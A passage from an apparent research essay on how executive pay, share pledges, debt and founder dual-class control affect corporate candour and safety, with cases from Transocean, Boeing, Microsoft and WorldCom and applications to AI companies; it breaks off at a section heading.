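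This is closer to how AI companies communicate than the accounting studies are. The law and stock exchange rules largely determine when a listed company publishes its accounts, but managers can usually choose which week to announce a new product or partnership. An AI company could time a demonstration in the same way. Even if the announcement were entirely true, investors who bought during the temporary rise in the share price would have paid too much.

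As in the investment studies, the fixed vesting dates make the finding more persuasive than a simple correlation between pay and publicity. The share price rose only temporarily, which also fits better with executives timing announcements than with companies simply having good news to report. But the result covers only announcements that companies made, so it doesn't establish that executives suppressed bad news in the same months, which would be harder to detect and more worrying for safety.

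An executive who is about to receive new options has the opposite incentive, to keep the share price low, because the price on the grant date usually becomes the exercise price. Bad news released just before a grant may therefore be no more candid than good news released just before a sale. A researcher applying this method to AI companies would need grant dates as well as vesting dates.

### Pledged shares and honesty

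Shen and Zhang's finding on earnings manipulation in Taiwan fits the theory that being close to a margin call makes leaders less candid. So does the link Zhang reported between share pledging and corporate misconduct in China.

However, owners may borrow against their shares because their businesses are in trouble, and managers of troubled companies have other reasons to manipulate the accounts. Reducing the pledges at such a company wouldn't necessarily make its accounts more accurate. Taiwan's 2011 voting law offers a better test. If pledging causes misreporting, discretionary accruals should have fallen more at the companies whose insiders had to cut their pledges the most.

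If manipulation appeared only when the share price was near the margin threshold, it would be much harder to attribute to the general character of people who pledge shares. Researchers would need the terms of each loan to test this properly, and companies seldom publish them.

The buyback studies may be the most useful pledging research on public claims, since some Taiwanese companies with heavy pledging announced more than they bought back. Like a forecast about a future AI system, a buyback announcement is easy to make, can lift the share price at once, and doesn't bind the company to follow through.

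### From company accounts to claims about AI

A listed company has to prepare its accounts under common rules, and an outside auditor checks them every year. If the figures turn out to be wrong, the company may have to restate them, and researchers can count these restatements. Claims about what an AI system can do mostly don't go through a similar process. Independent groups test some systems after release, but no auditor has to approve a chief executive's statement about what next year's model will do, and a company that misses its forecast doesn't publish a correction.

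That difference could change which kind of pay matters. The argument about vega depends on misreporting being risky, because the share price may fall if the truth comes out. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* also covers the case where a misleading statement raises the share price without making it riskier. Delta should then encourage the statement, and vega should make no difference. A vague claim about progress towards human-level AI may fit this case because it is hard to disprove. Claiming that a model passed a particular test is riskier, since outsiders may be able to repeat the test.

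The reassuring result for founders with plain shares may therefore not apply to vague capability claims. A founder with a $1 billion stake and no options would gain $50 million if an exaggerated forecast raised the share price by 5%, and would be unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The founder might still be careful, to protect their reputation or because a long-term holder gains nothing from a rise that later reverses. The motive to exaggerate is stronger if the founder is about to sell shares, borrow against them or raise money for the company.

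Exaggerating a company's use of AI, or what its AI can do, is often called AI washing. The accounting studies can't establish whether executives with more equity do it more, because they measured errors in profits, not claims about technology. To find out, researchers would first need to measure exaggeration, perhaps by comparing what companies say about AI in earnings calls with their patents, the number of AI specialists they employ, or the later performance of their products. They would then need to match companies carefully, because a company with advanced AI is likely to talk about it more and may also pay its leaders heavily in stock. If they relied on a simple correlation, they could mistake that enthusiasm for dishonesty.

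Vesting dates might provide a cleaner test. If a company makes bolder claims about AI in the months when its executives' shares vest, but its products are no better in those months, technical progress probably doesn't explain the bolder claims. The test would work best for statements that outsiders can later check, such as a release date or a score on a public benchmark. It would miss an executive who exaggerated all year.

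## Statistical studies of pay and physical safety, including safety bonuses

Faulty products, workplace accidents and pollution hurt people other than investors, as a dangerous AI system might, whereas false accounts mostly hurt investors. Regulators keep records of these harms, and researchers have used those records to test whether financial pressure on companies and their leaders makes harm more common. This is a more direct test of safety than any based on share prices or research budgets.

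### Option pay and product recalls

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argued that options make chief executives less careful, which later leads to product safety problems. According to a summary by Public Citizen, a consumer group, they studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and averaged options' share of each chief executive's pay over two years. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to recall a product afterwards, and recalled products more often. A press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) says that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. This is presumably a relative increase, for example from 10% to 13.5%. Few large companies would change pay that much now, because most have moved away from options.

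These companies chose their own pay plans, so this evidence is weaker than the natural experiments on options. A company that launches many new products may favour options and also have more products to recall. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because companies often have some say in when to announce them, and a candid company might recall a product that a secretive one would leave on sale. If options also discourage candour, as some of the misreporting studies suggest, the recall figures would understate the harm.

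Wowak and colleagues found a weaker link when the chief executive was a founder or had served for a long time. This may be because such executives already own large stakes, or because they know their products better. The study didn't cover restricted stock.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

A company that falls slightly short of stock analysts' earnings forecasts may see its share price drop, so managers who expect a narrow miss have a reason to cut costs or push for extra output. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat the forecasts with rates at other companies. They had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

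OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that just met the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies. For a company with 10,000 workers, that difference is about 46 more injuries a year. After adjusting for other factors, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met the forecasts.

General financial trouble doesn't easily explain this pattern, because companies that missed the forecasts had lower injury rates than companies that just met them. The extra injuries were also associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice. Stein's theory predicts such cuts.

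The study measured pressure from forecasts, not pay, and managers may worry more about losing their jobs than about the value of their shares. Researchers could test the role of pay by checking whether injuries rise in years when more of a chief executive's stock vests. At an AI company, a promised release date might create similar pressure, leading testers to work longer hours and managers to drop some tests.

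### Debt, cash and accidents

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied whether companies become less safe when they are short of money, using data on 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Within the same workplace, injuries were 5.6% higher the year after the parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets). A workplace with 1,000 employees and the average injury rate would have about 44 injuries instead of 41. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

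Injuries didn't predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing. But Cohn and Wardlaw don't regard this comparison as strong evidence of cause and effect, so they also studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had but not others. A 2004 tax law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The credit crisis that began in 2007 hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt due. Rising oil prices gave oil producers more cash to spend on their other businesses.

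Across the three tests, injuries tended to fall when companies got more cash and rise when they had less, especially at companies with more debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, but some other factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three tests.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. An AI company short of cash might likewise complete every required test while giving its staff less time to look for unexpected problems.

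Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after companies broke loan conditions and their creditors gained more control, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs.

None of these studies concerns share pledges. A company's debt drains its cash every year, but a founder's personal loan drains it only if the founder uses company money to support the share price. The Taiwanese buyback studies suggest that some owners do this, and Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that workplaces become more dangerous when cash is short. To establish that pledging leads to injuries, researchers would need to compare accident records at companies with and without pledged shares.

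Workers can demand higher wages for a dangerous job, so an employer pays for some of the risk it creates, but people living near a factory can't demand payment in the same way. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. The study didn't examine pay, but it supports Shavell's prediction that companies take less care when they won't have to pay for all the harm.

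### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Companies often owe executives pensions and deferred pay. An executive may lose much of this money if the company goes bankrupt, so a board can use it to encourage caution. Cassell, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Seeking Safety*, found that companies that owed their chief executives more of this money had less volatile shares, less debt and lower research spending. Naturally cautious executives may choose to defer more of their pay, so the deferred pay may not have caused the caution.

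Suppose the company in the earlier launch example owes $60 billion to creditors and $30 million in deferred pay to its leader. If an untested product fails and leaves the company worth $20 billion, creditors recover about a third of their money and the leader gets $10 million. The leader's expected payout is $28 million from launching untested and $30 million from testing. If the company has no other debt, however, it can pay the $30 million in full even after a failure, so the deferred pay gives the leader no reason to test. Microsoft lets executives defer part of their pay, but one failed product seems very unlikely to bankrupt the company.

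A clawback lets a company recover pay that an executive has already received. Since 2023, listed US companies have had to adopt one for pay based on misstated accounts. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and colleagues (2015) found that companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily manipulated accruals less, but did more to raise profits through business decisions such as cutting discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel linked such cuts to injuries, so a clawback that covers only misstated accounts could conceivably lead to more injuries.

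A board can write a clawback policy that covers more than accounting errors. Boeing's 2026 *Proxy Statement* describes a policy that lets the company recover incentive pay if an executive's misconduct, or some kinds of negligence, compromised product safety, even if the accounts were correct. The policy will probably deter little unless executives expect the board to use it, and negligence by a particular executive may be hard to prove. Boeing also bans its executives from pledging shares.

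### Bonuses for safety and social goals

Many companies now tie part of their executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which often include safety. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023), a study covering many countries, found that companies performed better on such goals after adopting this practice, but their financial performance didn't improve. The pay may not have caused the improvement, since a company may add a goal to its bonus plan because it already intends to improve.

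*The Perilous and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) is much more sceptical. It examined the pay plans of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and found that most goals covered only a small part of what matters to workers, customers and the public. Rewarding that part may draw effort away from the rest, which is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that outsiders could almost never check whether an executive had earned the pay tied to these goals. Transocean, Boeing and Microsoft have published enough about their plans to test these criticisms.

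### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Nine of the dead worked for Transocean, the drilling contractor that ran the rig. Transocean nonetheless told shareholders that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The SEC asked for an explanation, and Transocean (2011) replied with the formulas it used to measure safety performance.

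Safety determined 25% of each executive's annual bonus. Half of that share depended on the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one incident, the same as an injury that needed more than minor first aid. The target rate was 0.73 and the actual rate was 0.74, which earned 95% of the target payment.

The other half depended on how serious each incident could have been, with scores ranging from 1 point for something needing minor first aid to 30 for a possible death. The result was 35.4 points per 200,000 hours, better than the target of 38.0, and earned 135%. Overall, the formula gave executives 115% of their target payment for safety in a year when 11 people died on one of the company's rigs.

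This could happen because even a potentially fatal incident added little to the severity rate. If employees worked 40 million hours that year (an illustrative figure), the company recorded about 7,080 severity points, and one such incident would add 30 points, or 0.15 to the rate. The scale apparently had no higher value for an incident that could kill dozens. Neither measure counted the oil spill. The managers in charge of the rig gave each incident its first score, which the company then reviewed.

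The board's pay committee could override the formula. On the chief executive's recommendation, it paid nothing for the injury rate, which lowered the safety payment to 67.4% of target. Executives received 44.8% of their target bonuses overall, mainly because the company missed its goals for cash flow and the cost of new rigs. A year earlier, after deaths in four regions, the committee had cancelled all of the executives' bonuses. Such discretion can correct a bad result, but an executive who can't predict how a committee will use it has a weaker reason to prevent accidents.

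After widespread press coverage, Transocean's senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*). The donation came to $250,000 (SkyTruth, *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families*, 2011).

### Boeing after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. In 2023 Boeing had based 75% of its annual bonus scores on financial results and 25% on operations. The Advisors' Blog's *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024) reproduces the company's statement that it raised the operations share to 60% for the division that builds airliners. Every operational goal now concerned safety or quality.

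One of the new goals was to reduce "traveled work", meaning jobs done out of sequence. Traveled work had contributed to the blowout, according to AJOT's *Boeing CEO's 2023 pay rose 45% before blowout sparked crisis*. It happens all the time in factories, so Boeing could measure a cause of serious accidents without waiting for another one. In this respect its plan was much better than Transocean's.

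Boeing also cut that year's long-term stock awards by about 22%, to match the fall in its share price since the accident. Part of each award would shrink by a quarter if the company was late in completing two safety tasks, and disappear if it was more than a year late. The tasks were a survey of safety culture and new limits on when an unfinished aircraft could move along the production line. Boeing could complete the survey on time even if the results showed a terrible safety culture. The penalty for lateness would also matter only if the shares would otherwise pay something, which depended on cash flow. The previous batch, for 2023 to 2025, paid nothing because cash flow was too low.

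For 2024, Boeing's airliner division scored 0%, the departing chief executive received no bonus, and the average payout to top executives was 14% of target, according to the company's *2025 Investor Update* (2025). Safety and quality made up most of the division's score, so it apparently earned nothing for either.

For 2025, Boeing replaced the separate divisional scores with a single company-wide score, based 80% on financial results and 20% on safety and carrying out its business plan. The weight on safety and quality at the airliner division therefore fell from 60% to less than 20% after one year. The board gave the individual safety goals no fixed weights and judged them as a whole. The company scored 131%, and its new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, received a bonus of $3.93 million.

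Boeing argues that building aircraft correctly the first time also improves its cash flow, earnings and revenue. That is plausible for defects the factory has to fix before delivery, but less so for a rare fault that might appear years later. In 2025 Boeing made 55% of most top executives' long-term awards in options with an exercise price 20% above the share price. It said its business was too uncertain to set long-term targets, and dropped the options in early 2026. Wowak and colleagues' findings suggest that options are a poor choice for a company trying to make safer products.

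### Microsoft's security category

Microsoft sells AI systems, and its scheme is the closest of the three to a bonus for AI safety. For the financial year that ended in June 2025, Microsoft added a security category to its annual cash bonuses. The category counted for 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus, while revenue and operating income counted for 70%. The board scored Nadella at 140% for security, out of a maximum of 200%.

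Security therefore accounted for $1.05 million of Nadella's $9.56 million bonus. If the board had given security a score of zero, he would still have received about $8.5 million, $1 million more than the target. The board cited work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers and progress on goals such as protecting identity systems. Effort on that scale is probably useful, but it doesn't show how often attackers got in, and outsiders can't tell what would have earned a score of 100% or 180%.

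Nadella's target stock award of $50 million depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns. Growth in revenue from Xbox games and services counted for 15% of the award, or about $7.5 million at target, ten times the amount tied to security. The next year, Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million because of weaker Xbox revenue, according to *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026).

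The table compares the safety part of each chief executive's target pay with the total of salary, bonus and stock awards.

| Company and year | Safety part of bonus | Value at target | Part of total target pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transocean, 2010 | 25% | $225,000 | 3.1% | 115% by formula, 67.4% after override |
| Boeing, 2025 | 20%, including business execution | $600,000 | 2.7% | Whole bonus paid at 131% |
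| Microsoft, financial year 2025 | 10%, for security | $750,000 | 1.3% | 140% |

These amounts are too small to offset much pressure from stock. A 1.5% rise in the value of Nadella's target stock award would be worth as much as the entire target payment for security.

### Why a rare catastrophe doesn't fit a bonus formula

Suppose a company has 150 minor injuries a year. Chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about 12. A safety programme that prevented a fifth of the injuries would lower the count to about 120, and a board could see the improvement within a year or two.

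Suppose the same company has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and its leader can halve that chance. Even if the leader does nothing, the board will see no catastrophe in 99 years out of 100. The board would need centuries of results to tell a careful leader from a careless one.

Threatening to cancel a bonus doesn't solve this. If the leader would lose $1 million after a catastrophe, halving the risk saves them only $5,000 a year on average. The median S&P 500 chief executive in an earlier example would lose more than $3 million if a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%. For one year of halved risk to outweigh that loss, the penalty would have to be about $600 million, far more than most executives own.

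Boards reward safety results they can count, such as fewer minor injuries, but minor injuries and catastrophes can have different causes. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. US investigators blamed it partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve, a problem that a programme to prevent falls and sprains would not have fixed.

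The AI equivalent of the injury rate might be the number of rude or mildly harmful answers that users report. A company could halve that number without learning whether its most capable model would help someone build a weapon or evade its operators' control. A useful measure would have to cover the causes of severe harm and change often enough to score every year. People who don't report to the chief executive should do the scoring. The measure also shouldn't penalise honest reporting, because a leader whose bonus falls with every reported incident gains when staff report fewer.

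A board could, for example, ask an outside team to plant 50 dangerous flaws in test versions of a model each year, and pay the leader more when the company's own checks found more of them. If the checks improved from catching 80% of the flaws to 90%, the expected count would rise from 40 to 45, while chance would typically move it by about three, so the score would be noisy but still informative. But it would cover only the kinds of flaw that the outside team thought to plant.

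## Studies of founder control and unequal voting rights

A safety bonus relies on a board that can set the leader's pay and, if necessary, replace the leader. A founder with most of the votes chooses the directors, so the board has much less power over that founder than over a hired chief executive. Such control usually comes from dual-class shares. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that about 35% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had dual-class shares, up from about 10% in 2000. Most technology companies that listed from 2020 to 2025 had them.

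Suppose an AI company's safety team asks for three more months of testing, which would lower the share price by 5%. A hired chief executive might refuse, for fear that unhappy shareholders will vote out the directors or sell to a hostile bidder. A founder with 53% of the votes can agree, because nobody can take over the company or change its board without the founder's consent. But the founder can also refuse, and a director who objects may lose their seat. The other shareholders can do little except sell.

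### Separating votes from ownership

An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, so researchers studying leaders with large stakes can't tell which of the two affects the leaders' behaviour. Dual-class companies let researchers separate them. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, studied US dual-class companies, where insiders held on average about 60% of the votes but 40% of the claim on profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when they had more votes.

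Companies choose their share structures, which makes cause and effect hard to establish. Gompers and colleagues therefore used facts that might predict a dual-class structure without directly affecting a company's value, such as whether it was named after a person. The estimates were similar but less certain. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this solves the problem, because a company named after a person probably has a founder or family in charge, which can itself affect its value. They also point out that the link between insiders' votes and company value almost entirely lost statistical significance in these tests, while the link between insiders' ownership and value mostly kept it. The evidence that insider ownership helps shareholders is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra votes harm them.

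*Incentives vs. Control* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2004), an earlier paper, also covered investment. Sales growth, spending on equipment, and combined spending on research and advertising tended to be higher when insiders had a larger claim on profits and lower when they had more votes. The benefit of insiders' ownership to company value peaked when they held about 33% of the claim on profits, and the harm from their voting power peaked at about 45% of the votes.

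Gompers and colleagues concluded that ownership encourages aggressive strategies and that secure control leads managers to invest too little, though they acknowledged that they hadn't shown causation statistically. At an AI company, investing less might be safer if it meant developing new models more slowly, but not if it meant spending less on testing them.

### What controlling insiders do with company money

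Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for decisions that might explain the lower values. They studied up to 503 US companies from 1995 to 2003 and divided the percentage of votes insiders held by the percentage of profits they had a claim to. The average ratio was about 2.2. A founder with 53% of the votes and 10% of the shares has a ratio of 5.3.

When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, an extra dollar of company cash was worth 8 cents less to shareholders, and an extra dollar of capital spending was worth 27 cents less. The chief executive also received $1.05 million more a year, compared with average pay of $3.5 million. When these companies announced an acquisition, their shares did about one percentage point worse over five days.

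The acquisitions also provide some evidence on how controlling insiders respond to criticism. Among the quarter of deals that investors liked least, companies with the lowest ratios had an estimated 9.3% chance of withdrawing, compared with 0.6% for those with the highest. The sample included only 24 withdrawn deals, so these percentages are rough. An insider who sincerely believed in a deal would also go ahead with it, so the result could reflect overconfidence as much as self-interest. A founder who ignores investors' opinion of an acquisition may still listen to engineers who have found a dangerous flaw.

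The ratio of insiders' votes to their ownership hardly changed from year to year, so they probably didn't adjust their holdings just before spending badly. But Masulis and colleagues couldn't rule out other unmeasured differences. The ratio also rises when insiders own less, so some of the harm attributed to their votes may come from their small stakes.

Most dual-class companies in those years were family or media companies, and few resembled a young AI company. A study by Anderson and others, which Adams and Ferreira review, found that a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies from 2001 to 2017. Outside investors in these family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more a year than investors in ordinary non-family companies. A lower share price may therefore partly compensate investors for accepting a controlling family.

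Unequal voting rights also let a founder sell shares without losing control. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied 142 US companies that adopted them between 1978 and 1998. Over three years, insiders' ownership fell by five percentage points while their share of the votes rose by 13. Where insiders sold at least 2% of the company's equity, capital spending increased and earnings volatility rose from below the industry norm to about average. These insiders had probably been cautious because so much of their wealth was in one company. An AI founder who sells shares but keeps control may likewise lose a financial reason for caution.

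### How the effects change with age

Young companies seem to benefit more from founder control than old ones. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compared US dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar companies that had one class of shares. Adams and Ferreira report that, in the 563 matched pairs, average Tobin's Q (market value relative to assets) at the end of the listing year was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others. The advantage lasted about six years and then became a discount of about 0.2.

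Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early advantage. The later discount occurred mainly in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and ownership had widened, usually because insiders had sold shares. The early advantage may have arisen because investors valued these founders' ideas, but it could also have arisen because founders of popular companies can demand better voting terms.

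*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) reduced this problem by following companies that changed their share structure between 1971 and 2022. About 230 adopted unequal votes after listing, and about 350 abolished them. Adopters' Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 in the year of adoption, relative to companies that kept equal votes, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten years. Their patent output rose and stayed higher. Adopters and companies that kept equal votes had followed similar trends before the change, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between different companies.

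But the companies still chose when to switch. Most presumably did so decades ago, because US stock exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes since 1994.

Kim and colleagues explain the rise in patents with a model in which a founder's work is worth much more inside the company than elsewhere. If shareholders can dismiss the founder once the work is done, the founder has less reason to do it. Secure control removes that risk, but it also lets the founder take more personal benefits as the company ages. The rise in patents seems to conflict with the lower investment that Gompers and colleagues found, though Kim and colleagues measured inventions after a change, while Gompers and colleagues compared spending across companies. Neither study measured safety, and an AI company could file more patents even if it did less testing.

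### Whether secure founders are more candid

Leaders who don't fear dismissal have less reason to hide bad results. In *Dual-Class Firms and Voluntary Disclosure of Earnings Guidance*, Dayani found that dual-class companies gave investors more earnings forecasts, especially when the news was bad. The difference was larger at companies that founders controlled or managed, and it grew as companies aged. Dayani attributes this to insiders' protection from market pressure. Research by Palas and Solomon, which Adams and Ferreira also review, suggests that dual-class companies produce more reliable financial reports.

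Other findings differ. Wang and Yang cite earlier studies that linked dual-class shares to less informative earnings, less voluntary disclosure and more earnings management. *Do Family Firms Provide More or Less Voluntary Disclosure?* (Chen, Chen and Cheng, 2008) found that family companies issued fewer forecasts and held fewer investor calls, but gave more warnings of poor earnings. Controlling owners may communicate less overall and still disclose bad financial news promptly.

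That habit may not extend to safety. Dayani found that dual-class managers gave more forecasts when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and poor earnings become public within weeks anyway. A worrying result from an AI company's internal tests might never become public. Voting control also can't protect a founder from a lender, so a founder who has 53% of the votes but is close to a margin call still has a strong reason to delay bad news.

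### Stake, votes and job security

A large stake, a majority of votes and protection from dismissal often go together but have different effects. The stake determines how much a leader loses when the company loses value, and the votes determine who chooses the board. Job security also depends on whether directors, lenders and early investors can persuade the leader to resign. The founders in the table each own 10% of a company, as in the earlier dual-class example.

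| Leader | Part of any loss borne | Votes | Who can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired chief executive with a small stake | 0.3% | 0.3% | The board |
| Founder and chief executive with ordinary shares | 10% | 10% | The board |
| Founder and chief executive with ten votes per share | 10% | 53% | The board, but the founder can replace the directors |
| Founder with ten votes per share who has hired a chief executive | 10% | 53% | Nobody, because the founder's power comes from the votes |

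Chief executives of dual-class companies lose their jobs about as often as others do. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compared 79 venture-backed US dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. The median chief executive stayed 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the gap, since buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones. Poor performance accounted for an estimated 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

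Adams and Ferreira also found no meaningful difference in tenure in a broader sample that included 466 dual-class companies. Founders stayed about a year longer than other chief executives over the first decade, regardless of share structure.

The two founders of the ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, had 20 votes per share and about 48% of the votes when it listed in 2019. An investors' association warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later one of them, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive, and the company hired an outsider.

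But 48% isn't a majority, and many dual-class chief executives have far fewer votes. Field and Lowry found that in nearly 60% of dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017, the chief executive had less than 10% of the votes. The average tenure is therefore weak evidence about a founder who can outvote everyone else, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta and Elon Musk can at SpaceX. Aran and colleagues found that even chief executives with substantial voting power left after poor returns. But everyone can see poor returns. Directors would find it much harder to press a powerful founder to leave over a safety risk that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

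### The argument over time limits

The law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that unequal votes should expire after a set period, because they expect the risks and costs to grow over time. They warned that Lyft's founders might keep control for five or six decades, even if they became bad leaders. The findings on company age support their argument. Cremers and colleagues favour limits that take effect no earlier than seven years after listing.

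Founders rarely give up their extra votes voluntarily. In one study that Adams and Ferreira describe, only 15% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal votes by the end of the study. About two thirds of dual-class companies had a provision for ending unequal votes, but most of these provisions took effect only if the founder sold or transferred shares.

Defenders of founder control reply that a time limit on unequal votes does harm before it takes effect. Goshen and Hamdani argue that entrepreneurs value control because investors may later doubt their vision or ability. Kim and colleagues found that companies without a provision for ending unequal votes lost value at first when they moved to equal votes, while companies with one didn't. They counted provisions triggered by a founder's share transfers as well as time limits, so the result doesn't isolate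 the effect of time limits. They suggest that founders who expected to lose control had put less effort into the company, so its value had less far to fall. An equally simple explanation is that investors expected the change and had already allowed for it.

Another objection is that if founders accepted a lower price for their shares to keep control, it would be unfair for other shareholders to take that control away without paying for it. The law professor Joshua Mitts, in a 2019 post on a Columbia Law School blog, credits this argument to John Coffee, who nevertheless considers dual-class companies undesirable. Founders who can't keep their votes may also avoid the stock market, in which case the public would learn less about their companies.

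Belgium abolished unequal votes in 1934. Moortgat and others, whose research Adams and Ferreira discuss, found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted unequal votes some time after their founding and fell slightly at those that had started with them. This fits the evidence on company age, but the result may be less certain than the study suggests because a new law moves many share prices at once.

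Both sides mostly ask what is best for shareholders. When a founder's extra votes expire, the other shareholders can choose the board, and they may want less safety work than the founder does. In the earlier example of a product that could do $500 billion of harm, shareholders did better on average by skipping an expensive test. A founder who cared about people outside the company could insist on the test, but only while they controlled the company. A time limit that starts at listing also does not affect decisions an AI company makes before it lists.

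### When the owner's views decide the outcome

Suppose 100 companies without a controlling founder each test a new AI model for three months. Of 100 companies with a controlling founder, 50 test for six months and 50 don't test at all. The average is three months in both groups, so a study that compared averages would find that founder control has no effect on testing.

Two groups of companies with the same average testing time could still differ greatly in safety. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 10% without testing, 2% after three months of testing and 1% after six. If 100 companies without founder control each test for three months, they can expect two accidents. If 100 founders control their companies, and half skip testing while half test for six months, they can expect 5.5. If only five of those founders skipped testing and the rest tested for six months, they could expect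 about 1.5. With these invented numbers, founder control reduces accidents only if fewer than one founder in nine skips testing. No study of dual-class companies has measured that fraction for AI.

Some research supports the idea that founders' personal judgement matters more when they have power. Adams, Ferreira and Heitor Almeida found in 2005 that powerful chief executives had a greater effect on company performance, which could be good or bad, with particularly strong evidence for founders. In a theoretical model by Jiang and Laux, a board often lets a leader with a strong vision proceed even when it thinks the leader is wrong, because overruling the leader would weaken their motivation. If the leader is overconfident, such a board would not correct the error, even though it could.

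Employees may not correct a founder's mistaken view of the risks. Van den Steen's model predicts that leaders with strong beliefs attract and keep employees who share them. A founder who takes safety seriously may therefore build a staff that looks for dangers, while one who dismisses the risks may gradually lose the people most likely to object.

A controlling founder's past decisions are probably a better guide to how they will handle safety than the average dual-class company. A delay that cost the founder money, or a decision to let an independent team stop a launch, is stronger evidence than a speech about safety. But a founder who can change the board may also be able to withdraw the team's power later.

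## Case records of leaders who borrowed against their shares

Investigations and company filings sometimes show what a leader and a board did on the day of a margin call, a detail rarely found in studies that estimate the average effect of share pledges across many companies. The fullest record comes from WorldCom, a US telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002.

### Bernard Ebbers at WorldCom

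WorldCom grew in the 1990s by buying other companies, largely with its own shares, so its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, needed the share price to keep rising. He also had a personal reason to care about the price, because he had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars against his WorldCom shares while building up other businesses, including a yacht builder and a Canadian cattle ranch of about 500,000 acres (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers joined WorldCom's board after the company admitted false accounting.

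WorldCom's share price fell from $62 in June 1999 to less than $37 in April 2000, and Bank of America made a margin call. By 6 September the price was about $30, and the board's pay committee agreed to lend Ebbers $50 million of the company's money and pay him a $10 million bonus. According to minutes that a lawyer wrote weeks later, the committee feared that the price would fall further if Ebbers sold shares.

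Ebbers's share sale is the clearest documented link in the case between a margin call and a lack of candour. He had used up the loan by late September, and he asked a company lawyer what would happen if he were forced to sell shares and WorldCom issued an earnings warning about a week later. On 28 September he agreed to sell three million shares for $70 million. WorldCom disclosed weaker revenue forecasts on 1 November. Beresford and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that Ebbers had important undisclosed information when he sold, although Ebbers had told the lawyer that the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, saw no such problem.

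The committee kept helping Ebbers, and by April 2002 he owed WorldCom about $408 million, including interest, for direct loans and for payments it had made on his bank debts. WorldCom charged him a lower interest rate than it paid on its own debt, and until 2002 it had no claim on his assets that ranked ahead of his other creditors. Ebbers would have kept the gains if the share price had recovered, while WorldCom's shareholders bore much of the risk that it wouldn't. He spent somewhere between $12 million and $33 million of the money on his yacht and rice businesses.

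### Whether the loans caused the fraud

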